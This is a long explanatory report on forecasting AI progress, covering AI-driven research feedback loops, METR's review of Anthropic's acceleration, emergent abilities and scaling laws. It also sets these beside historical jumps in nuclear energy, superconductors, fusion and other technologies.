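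Cunningham and colleagues then compared this threshold with the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff had reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If AI had made the staff four times as productive over that period, each point would have added about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4. That is three-fifths of the threshold, which corresponds to a k of about 0.6 and a total of 2.5. They think the staff's estimate was very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which works out to only 2% to 4% per point.

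The result also depends on the other inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. They expect each new point to help researchers more than earlier points did, so they don't claim that the loop will stay below the threshold.

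Naam is more sceptical and thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which would put k between 0.1 and 0.2. By the simple formula, feedback would then add only 11% to 25% to the speed of progress. Part of his evidence comes from OpenAI, whose models completed 86% of research tasks shorter than 15 minutes without human help. The length of task they could complete 80% of the time stayed at about 15 minutes through the first seven months of 2026. Naam estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol's corresponding figure on METR's tests would have been about four hours. He admits the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable, but a gap that large is a good reason to distrust benchmark scores as a measure of research ability.

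### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Newer evidence from inside Anthropic suggests a stronger effect. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to results from unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the company's version of the ECI had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

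METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of it. If so, AI's help raised the speed from 1 to about 1.8. If the feedback had already taken full effect, that increase would imply a k of about 0.44. Even METR's lowest estimate of the overall speed, 1.3, would imply an increase of about 24% from AI, close to the top of the range implied by Naam's estimate. METR's findings therefore count against his view that the loop is that weak, but they don't show that k has reached 1.

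Anthropic's published estimates had also been rising. In the newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that the company put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in one document and about 1.7 times in another. METR got a higher figure by including newer internal models. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed apart from one jump. Naam had no access to the internal results when he wrote in September.

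Anthropic's most dramatic measurements are also its least reliable. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If each ECI point raises productivity by 15%, a doubling takes about five points, so their answers would put the loop above the threshold if the newer model scored less than five points higher. But METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company equally. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, citing the survey's sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers.

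METR's main result has weaknesses too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate how much research ability has improved, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. A new training method can also speed up progress without any feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* links an earlier acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models. One test that allowed few attempts and no outside tools showed no acceleration.

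Outsiders can't check how METR separated these causes because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR accepts no payment from AI companies, which makes its judgement more credible but doesn't replace the missing data. In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals, saying the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

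### What each side expects

Naam expects very fast progress but doubts it will run away without a major conceptual breakthrough. Noahpinion summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where answers are easy to check and AI systems can practise thousands of times. He expects much faster progress once AI matches the best researchers. METR found no major bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next year, but it changed its mind several times during the investigation and had little confidence in that conclusion.

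Even a k above 1 needn't produce an explosion within days, because each improvement has to go into a new model before it can help again. With a k of 1.5 and six months between models, the effect of an improvement takes about ten months to double. Faster research can shorten that time only if it also shortens the cycle. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that growth can become infinite at a definite date only if the time needed to go round the loop rapidly approaches zero.

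An acceleration can also end when it meets one of the bottlenecks described earlier. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that relies on two processes that use equal amounts of computing, where AI can improve only one. Even if that process came to need no computing at all, the whole system would become at most twice as efficient. They call the result a growth spurt. They also think AI might accelerate in coding and other easily checked work while improving much more slowly at everything else. That would be a sudden jump, but not to AGI. Genewein and colleagues expect some such friction to slow progress eventually, but say nobody knows when.

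### Seeing a jump before it happens

The missile was the easiest of these jumps to forecast, because rocket speed indicated both the approximate date and the size of the jump. The forecaster had to plot rockets while they were still useless for the task, alongside the technology that held the record. Aircraft range would have given similar warning of the 1919 flight, though the exact date also depended on a war and a newspaper's cash prize. In AI, the hard part is knowing which requirement matters, since a forecaster can track error rates for years without knowing what rate employers will accept.

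Forecasters can see in advance that a bottleneck is about to disappear if companies record how many hours people still work on each project and how long they wait for experiments. Small errors matter more as automation nears completion. A forecaster who mistakes 98% automation for 99% would predict a 100-fold speed-up instead of a 50-fold one.

Feedback is the hardest to anticipate, because AI companies have no equivalent of the neutron count. They would need to measure how much more research a team completes when it switches to a better model and nothing else changes, how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and how long each development cycle takes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff or twice the computing power.

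Measuring companies one at a time may miss a runaway loop. Burtsev shows that companies can form one together even if none has one on its own. If two companies each have a k of 0.7 from their own research and gain another 0.4 from each other's, their combined k is 1.1, which is above the threshold even though each company's internal loop is well below it.

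## Predicting when larger models gain new abilities

AI companies have no equivalent of the neutron count, but they can predict one property of a larger model before they train it. If p is the probability a language model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, its loss is the average of −log(p) over a large sample of text. Better predictions mean a lower loss. Loss falls smoothly as models get bigger and train on more text, and researchers call this regularity a scaling law. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely used formula:

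L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The constant e is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, since no model can always predict the next word. Developers work out the constants by training small models, then calculate the loss of a much larger one. If α is 0.3, for example, ten times as many weights will halve the second term.

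Users care about what a model can do, which is harder to predict from the formula than its loss. A model's score on a particular task can stay flat while its loss falls, then rise quickly.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

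People can easily mistake a model's lack of scale for a flaw in its design. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the design might be at fault and recommended trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times as much training computation. A forecaster who had followed the developers' advice would have waited for a design change that the task didn't need.

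### The dispute about scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all L of its steps are right. If the model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, its chance of a correct answer is p^L.

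| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Between the first row and the second, accuracy on single steps rises from 90% to 99%, but someone who looks only at 50-step tasks sees the model go from useless to fairly good. By the same formula, the length of task a model completes half the time is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes this length about ten times as long, so a steady fall in the error rate could produce the steady exponential growth seen in time horizons. Real agents can also notice and fix their mistakes, which would let them finish longer tasks than the formula predicts.

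Schaeffer and his co-authors tested their explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped when an answer had to be completely right, but the models improved smoothly with size when the researchers counted the wrong digits in the same answers. Small tests had also made the improvement look more sudden, because a model that answers 0.5% of questions correctly has about a 60% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test and appearing unable to do the task. On much larger tests, even the smallest models did better than chance.

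They also went back to BIG-Bench, the collection of over 200 tests that supplied many of the original examples. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two scores, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this when they found that, on six tasks, small models were giving more probability to the right answers while their scores were still close to chance. But they couldn't predict from this how large a model would have to be before its score rose.

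A test can also show a false jump in ability because it averages easy and hard questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether the jump still appears with a different scoring method, set of questions or prompt.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

An all-or-nothing score is often the right one for the user. For example, a bank payment is wrong if even one digit of the account number is wrong. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that in many practical and policy settings, the result people care about is all or nothing. In those cases the jump in usefulness is real, and the smoother score is valuable because it gives some warning of it.

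Some jumps also remain when researchers use a smoother score, such as the probability a model gives to the correct answer. Snell and colleagues found such jumps on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. A smoother score can also show progress where there is none. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives the example of two models that ignore the question yet get Brier scores of 1.5 and 0.75. The Brier score measures the error in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that is always certain of the first option would average 1.5 if the correct answers were evenly spread, and one that gives every option 25% would get 0.75. The second model scores better because it is less overconfident, but it is no better at identifying the correct answer.

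Changes inside a network can be abrupt too. The best-known case is grokking, which researchers first saw in small networks learning clock arithmetic, where numbers start again from zero after reaching a maximum. The network first memorises the sums in its training set but does badly on others. If training goes on long enough, it quite suddenly gets the unseen sums right. Its loss on those sums also drops sharply, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain the sudden improvement.

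In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out that one such network did its sums by treating numbers as positions on a circle and adding them by rotation. They then devised progress measures that tracked how far this method had developed, and found that it had been forming gradually while accuracy on unseen sums was still poor. Accuracy jumped when the network discarded what it had memorised. Nanda and colleagues could design these measures only after they had understood the finished network, which limits their use for forecasting.

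*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, reports abrupt changes in continuous scores, the loss on single examples and internal representations. It concludes that the choice of score explains some emergent abilities but not all. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, that changed abruptly at the same time. But an abrupt change while one network trains may not appear as a jump between the final scores of a smaller model and a larger one, because both may go through the change before training ends.

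### Extending a smoother score

The simplest way to forecast a jump in ability is to extend the trend in an underlying score, such as the share of steps a model gets right. Suppose a developer's best model gets 90% of steps right, and each tenfold increase in computation has halved the error rate. Over three more such increases, the success rate on tasks that require 50 correct steps would rise from 0.5% to 8%, 28% and 53%. If each increase cuts the error rate by only 40%, the success rate reaches 34% after three increases and passes 50% only after a fourth. A small mistake about the trend can therefore make the forecast of the required computation wrong by a factor of ten.

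Extending the trend from existing models can work very well once they have begun to do a task. Snell and colleagues credit OpenAI with forecasting performance on such tasks across a thousandfold increase in computation. Forecasting is much harder when every existing model performs at chance, because there may be no trend to extend.

### Fine-tuning smaller models

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast an ability before any model had shown it. They fine-tuned small models, which means training them further on examples of the task, and found that the ability appeared in weaker models than it did without fine-tuning. With more examples, it appeared in even weaker models.

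The researchers used OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, saved at many points during training. For each amount of fine-tuning data, they plotted the models' scores against their pretraining loss. As the loss fell, the score stayed flat and then began to climb, and the bend marked where the ability appeared. They fitted a curve to how the bend moved as they added data, then extended the curve back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast where the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

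The researchers fitted the curve using only the smallest models and checked it against the larger ones. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 of the loss at which the ability actually appeared. They then left out the stronger small models to see how early they could have made the forecast.

| Test | Extra computation at which the forecast still worked |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
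| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

The forecasts failed with weaker models than these. On GSM8K, one forecast also failed between two that succeeded, probably because of noise. If a company quadruples its training computation every year, the method would give about a year's warning on MMLU and less than six months on CommonsenseQA. That is enough warning to be useful to a company planning its next model, but not to someone forecasting AGI decades ahead.

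In a harder case, Snell and colleagues tested Meta's LLaMA 2 models on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest model, with 70 billion weights, solved 0.16% of them. The researchers forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion weights, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this against.

### Using many public models

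Most studies of emergence compare only a few models, so a steep but smooth rise in performance can look like a jump. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) avoided this by comparing 77 public models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer has trained in the same way at different sizes.

A single combined score, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in the models' scores on standard tests, and three such scores accounted for about 97%. Within each model family, general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Computation alone was a poor predictor across families because some families gained more ability than others from the same amount of computation.

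Ruan and his co-authors then fitted an S-shaped curve linking the three combined scores to performance on a new task. They normally fitted it to the 47 models that had used the least computation and tested it on the other 30. On four tasks from the original list of emergent abilities, performance rose smoothly rather than jumping, and curves fitted to the weaker models predicted the stronger models' results well. The researchers published their forecasts in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion weights. The forecasts held up, which is better evidence than a good fit to models that already existed.

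The method has two limits. First, some of the weaker models must do at least slightly better than chance on the task, or there is no trend to fit a curve to. Second, forecasting a new model's performance on a task requires its scores on the standard tests. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from weaker agents, for example, but they also used GPT-4's own scores on those tests. For a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster would have to predict the scores first, and that prediction depends on how efficiently the model's developer uses computation.

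### Rare behaviour in a finished model

A model can also seem to gain an ability because more people use it. If a behaviour occurs once in a million requests, a test of 1,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of catching it, but it will almost certainly occur over ten million requests.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use small tests to forecast rare, undesirable responses. For each request, they estimated the probability that the model would give such a response, even if it usually didn't. They took the ten highest probabilities, fitted a line to how they rose with the number of requests, and extended it to a much larger number. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the test sizes in their main misuse experiment, 72% were that close.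 They underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

The tests never covered more than a thousandfold increase, and the small and large sets of requests came from the same source, but real users change what they ask once they learn what a model can do. The method also applies to one finished model, so it can't forecast what the next one will do. It does suggest that some abilities people discover after a model's release were already present, but appeared too rarely for the developer's tests to detect.

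### How often the trends hold

These successes involve tasks that researchers chose, and a forecaster needs to know how common such successes are. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported a reliable link between loss and performance. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, it jumped, rose and fell, showed no trend, varied too much to show a pattern, or got worse as models improved.

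The 39% probably understates what forecasters can do, because it counts only tasks that closely fit a simple formula. Ruan and colleagues' S-shaped curves would fail that standard even when their forecasts were good. Some tasks may also look unpredictable because the models tested are too similar. Lourie and colleagues found that BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study but did in another that covered a wider range of losses.

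A comparison of two studies found that performance on CommonsenseQA improved steadily in one but rose and fell in the other, even though both had trained models on some of the same text. The studies differed in details such as model design and the number of answer choices. On a test of conversational question answering, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which of two training sets looked better. A forecaster who relies on a trend from someone else's experiment may therefore get even its direction wrong.

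*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is more encouraging for developers who keep their training text the same. Models with the same loss then tend to have similar abilities, even if they differ in size or design. Each task still has its own curve, and some are unpredictable or fall before they rise. But developers can measure these curves on small models, and a larger model trained on the same mix of text will probably follow them.

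### Luck in training

Two models with the same design, size and training data can end up with different abilities. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and the random order of its training examples. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes, the models split into one group that did well on the longer numbers and another that failed.

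As the models got larger, the most common result switched suddenly from failure to success, but the share of models that succeeded rose much more gradually. The one real threshold was three layers, below which no model learned the general method. Models had to be well above that size before most of them succeeded.

Suppose a model's chance of learning an ability is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 54% chance of seeing a clean switch from failure to success, which could come at the second, third or fourth size, and a 39% chance of seeing a larger model fail after a smaller one has succeeded. The developer could easily attribute either result to size alone, when it also depended on chance.

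Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 0.5 billion weights. They reset the last layers of 80 copies, then further trained each entire copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored almost nothing and others scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. Copies of a model three times as large all scored about 25% or higher. The smaller models also split into two groups when measured by loss, so the all-or-nothing scoring didn't cause the split.

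The copies that scored almost nothing had failed to learn how to give a multiple-choice answer, which is a smaller failing than not knowing the subject. Resetting the last layers of an existing model and training it further is also only a cheaper substitute for training a large model from scratch. Because of the cost, nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a leading model to see how much they vary. Until someone does, a forecast for a single large model should give the probability that it will have the ability, as well as the size at which the ability will appear.

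### When the training method changes

A developer that keeps its method and data fixed can forecast loss well. It can often forecast scores on tasks its models have begun to do, and it can sometimes predict that an ability will appear within the next two- to fourfold increase in computation. All of these forecasts rely on earlier models trained in much the same way.

That condition is often not met. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar training computation can differ greatly because of later steps by developers, such as fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues warn that their own forecasts may not transfer to models that have a different design or learn from another model's answers.

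Their results also show that the threshold for an ability isn't fixed, since fine-tuning lets weaker models cross it. Wei and colleagues list an extreme case involving addition. GPT-3 needed 175 billion weights to add four- and five-digit numbers from a few examples in its prompt. But when researchers trained Google's LaMDA models to write out the intermediate steps, this began to help with eight-digit addition at only 40 million weights, with about 1/3,500 as much training computation. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the LaMDA models were trained specifically on addition. Still, a forecaster who treated GPT-3's size as the minimum for long addition would have overestimated it by a factor of thousands.

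The same problem arose with the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which test a more general ability. A forecaster who extended the nearly flat scores of early language models would have predicted success only in the very distant future, because those scores predated reasoning models. Developers could fit a new trend once they had several reasoning models to compare, but only after scores had already jumped.

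## How discoveries and jumps have upset other technology forecasts

Extending the flat ARC-AGI-1 scores would have repeated a mistake that forecasters made in older fields. They judged what was possible by what existing methods could do, and then somebody found another method. Other forecasters have made the opposite mistake, expecting a breakthrough within twenty years that still hadn't arrived after seventy.

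### Nuclear energy

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine. (Newspapers reported the speech in slightly different words.) He had good evidence from experiments in which physicists broke up nuclei by firing protons at them. A proton that hit a nucleus could release a lot of energy, but nearly all the protons missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they produced.

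Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech and by his own account found it irritating. He soon thought of a way around the problem. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, carry no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, it could sustain a chain reaction. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, but he didn't know which element would work, and the ones he tried failed. In December 1938 he told the British Admiralty that the patent it held was no longer worth keeping.

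That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that uranium nuclei had split in two. By the spring of 1939 several laboratories had shown that splitting a nucleus releases extra neutrons, and on 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor.

Rutherford was right that bombarding atoms with protons would not be a practical source of power. But he also knew about the neutron, which Chadwick had discovered in his laboratory, so he could have limited his claim to the methods physicists were already using. Szilard knew how a chain reaction would work, but in 1934 he couldn't have known whether any element would sustain one, so an honest forecast then would have ranged from a few years to never.

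Fission could have been discovered before 1938. Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split it without noticing. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but nobody followed this up. After Hahn and Strassmann's result, forecasting became much easier because the main unknown was now the number of neutrons each split released, which physicists could measure. Even then, Szilard recalled, Fermi at first put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%.

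The weapons that followed were a huge jump in explosive power for their weight. Grace compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of each. This figure had risen from 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, and in 1945 it reached about 4,500. She suggests several reasons for the jump, including a new source of energy, the need for a critical mass, and the Manhattan Project's budget of about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. She also notes that by the time physicists learned such weapons were possible, it was already well worth trying to build them on a huge scale. That helps explain why there was so little warning. When an idea comes long before anyone can afford to use it, forecasters can watch the cost fall, but in 1939 rich governments could start building almost at once.

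### Superconductors

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance when it is cold enough. The first one, found in 1911, was mercury, which has to be below 4.2 kelvin (K), or about −269°C. Room temperature is about 300 K. By 1973 the record had risen only to 23 K. Pickett (2018), in *Room Temperature Superconductivity Revolution*, recounts that the physicist Bruce Friday drew a straight line through the records that year and found that it would reach room temperature in about 2840. The record then didn't move for 13 years, so for a while even this forecast was too optimistic.

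Theory seemed to explain why. According to BCS theory, published in 1957, electrons in a superconductor form pairs because each one slightly deforms the crystal around it, which attracts another. The stronger this effect, the hotter the material can get before the pairs break up. But in 1968 Bill McMillan argued that there must be a natural limit, because too strong an interaction would make the crystal change its structure instead (Forgan, 2011, *Resistance is futile*). Marvin Cohen and Philip Anderson argued in 1972 that the mechanism could produce superconductivity only up to about 10 K. By 1986, according to *Upper limit for superconducting transition temperature in electron-phonon superconductors* (2025), physicists commonly believed that the limit was 30 to 40 K.

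Pickett credits Phil Allen and Bob Dynes with showing in 1975 that BCS theory set no maximum transition temperature. The supposed limit may have come more from the stalled temperature record than from the equations. *Vitaly Ginzburg and High Temperature Superconductivity* (2007) reports that many physicists thought a complete theory of superconductivity should predict a "sensible" maximum, around 30 K.

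The leading experimenter, Bernd Matthias, distrusted the theorists but reached a similar number from experience. In *The search for high-temperature superconductors*, he wrote in 1971 that 25 to 30 K was a realistic possibility and that room temperature would always be a "pipedream". He had found that the best superconductors had cubic crystals and a particular number of outer electrons per atom, and that the most promising compounds tended to be unstable. A few years later, a colleague asked him when they might see superconductivity at 77 K, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen. McKelvey, in *Understanding Superconductivity*, remembers the reply as "We're unlikely to see forty Kelvins during our lifetimes".

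The theorists and their harshest critic had both learned mostly from metals and alloys, so their agreement was weak evidence about other materials, though it might have impressed a forecaster in 1980.

Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, took the stalled record as a reason to give up on metals. Their own field was oxides, most of which don't conduct electricity. Their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-type oxides* (Bednorz and Müller, 1987), describes how close they came to failing. They began in 1983 with compounds of nickel and found nothing for more than two years. By 1985 they were wondering whether what they were looking for existed. Late that year Bednorz read a French article about an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper that chemists were studying as a catalyst. He made some within a day, but a visit from IBM's head of research and a long holiday delayed the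 measurement until January 1986. The resistance dropped sharply at 11 K, and within two weeks they had samples in which the drop began at 35 K. They were also lucky that their chemical process hadn't produced the compound they wanted, because that compound turned out not to be a superconductor.

Few people noticed at first. Forgan told his students that the data didn't convince him, and according to the American Physical Society, no other paper cited the result in 1986, but more than 1,000 did in 1987. Early that year Paul Chu and his collaborators replaced the lanthanum with yttrium and reached 93 K. The record had risen by an average of 0.41 K a year up to 1986, so the extra 58 K equaled about 141 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the year that had passed gives a jump of 140 years, the figure in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*.

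Plotting oxides separately, as a forecaster could have done with rockets, wouldn't have helped much. One oxide had superconducted at 0.3 K and later at 1.2 K. Two others reached 13 K in 1973 and 1975, and then there was no improvement for a decade. That record showed no steady trend and wouldn't have justified predicting 93 K by 1987. But 13 K was surprisingly high for materials with so few mobile electrons, which was a reason not to treat 30 K as a ceiling.

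The ceiling has since proved too low even for the mechanism it was meant to describe. In 2001 researchers found that magnesium diboride, which chemical suppliers had sold for years, superconducts at 39 K. In 2015 experimenters reached about 200 K with hydrogen sulphide, at up to two million times atmospheric pressure, after theorists had predicted both the material and the temperature. Recent calculations described in CFM's *What is the maximum critical temperature of conventional superconductors at ambient pressure?* put the maximum at ordinary pressure at around 100 to 120 K. Copper oxides probably superconduct by a different mechanism, so Bednorz and Müller seem to have found them by following the wrong theory. In 2011 physicists were still arguing about which theory was right (Mann, *High-temperature superconductivity at 25*).

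Matthias also made a mistake in the other direction, expecting superconductors that worked at 25 to 30 K to revolutionise electric motors and power transmission. The new ceramics worked at three times that temperature, and engineers could cool them with liquid nitrogen, which cost less than half as much as milk. Yet 24 years later Forgan still found practical uses technically difficult, because the ceramics can't bend round sharp corners and large currents don't pass easily from one crystal to the next. Matthias had treated temperature as the only threshold for usefulness, but the materials also had to be easy to make into wire.

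### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, as the Sun does. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that people would learn to control this release within two decades. He had some grounds for this, since the hydrogen bomb had already shown that fusion worked, and fission had gone from discovery to a working reactor in four years. In the 1971 article in which he dismissed room-temperature superconductors, Matthias called controlled fusion "a distinct possibility" because twenty years of progress had covered many orders of magnitude.

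In 2026 there is still no fusion power station. A reactor has to keep its fuel hot, dense and confined for long enough, and researchers measure progress by multiplying temperature, density and confinement time. From the 1960s to the 1990s this product rose about as fast as the number of transistors on a chip. Then it slowed, because the next improvement required a much larger machine. That machine is ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, which isn't designed to generate electricity. In 2024 its managers delayed the start of research to 2034 and the first use of full-power fuel to 2039.

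In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. If that is the method Bhabha had in mind, it took 67 years instead of the 20 he predicted. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the fusion energy was only about 1% of the electricity used.

Bhabha couldn't have known how easily hot fuel escapes from a magnetic field, because researchers learned this mostly by building machines that leaked. Matthias could have asked how many orders of magnitude remained and what each would require. Supporters of fusion also blame low funding. In a 1976 plan, the American government gave different dates for different budgets and warned that a reactor might never be built with the smallest one. Actual spending was even lower. This is a fair defence of the plan, but not of Bhabha, who didn't make his date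 conditional on funding.

Fusion fits poorly with the idea that people predict effort better than insight. The principle was known before Bhabha made his forecast, and most of the remaining work was engineering. But nobody had built anything similar, so the engineers had no record of how long each part should take.

### How often progress jumps

We can't tell from stories like these how common jumps are, because people remember the spectacular ones. Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts tried to find out by measuring jumps. They collected about ninety possible examples by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google for pictures of abrupt graphs, then investigated the promising ones for which they could find data (AI Impacts, 2019).

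For each technology, the researchers chose a metric, such as the longest bridge span, and judged whether past progress looked linear or exponential. They then calculated how many years ahead of that trend each new record was, as with the 93 K superconductor. They called a discontinuity large if the record was at least 100 years ahead, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the record plainly broke it.

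AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends and reports ten events that caused a large, robust discontinuity in at least one.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | more than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
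| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | more than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
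| Yttrium superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Some of these jumps mattered less than one would expect from their size. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and carried a small payload. Germany may have been able to build one years earlier but seen no reason to. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed within weeks. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but lost money for years.

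The *Great Eastern* also shows that the size of a surprise depends on the trend line chosen. Naval ships had been growing at an accelerating rate that fitted a hyperbola, a curve that heads towards infinity at a definite date. The ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve, compared with 400 years ahead of a different trend line. But a forecaster using the hyperbola would also have had to predict that ships would soon become infinitely large.

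Several famous inventions caused no such jump. AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate in the ratings of chess programs, or in American deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, though that trend covered only two years.

### What the rates mean

AI Impacts found large, robust discontinuities in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance of one per year, or 1% per decade, but on average these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. A simple example with similar figures shows how jumps can be rare in any given year and still account for this much progress. In a hypothetical case, three trends each run for 300 years and normally gain one unit a year, and one of them also has a single jump of 200 units. A third of the trends have a jump,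 and there is one jump in 900 years of observation, or 0.11% a year. In the trend that jumped, 200 of the 500 units came at once, which is 40%. The other two got nothing from jumps, so the average share is 13%.

Jumps can therefore be rare in any one year and still matter a great deal over the life of a technology. A forecaster who ignores them will be right in most decades. But if her forecast depends on ten separate trends over twenty years, and each trend independently has a 0.1% chance of jumping each year, the chance that at least one will jump is about 18%.

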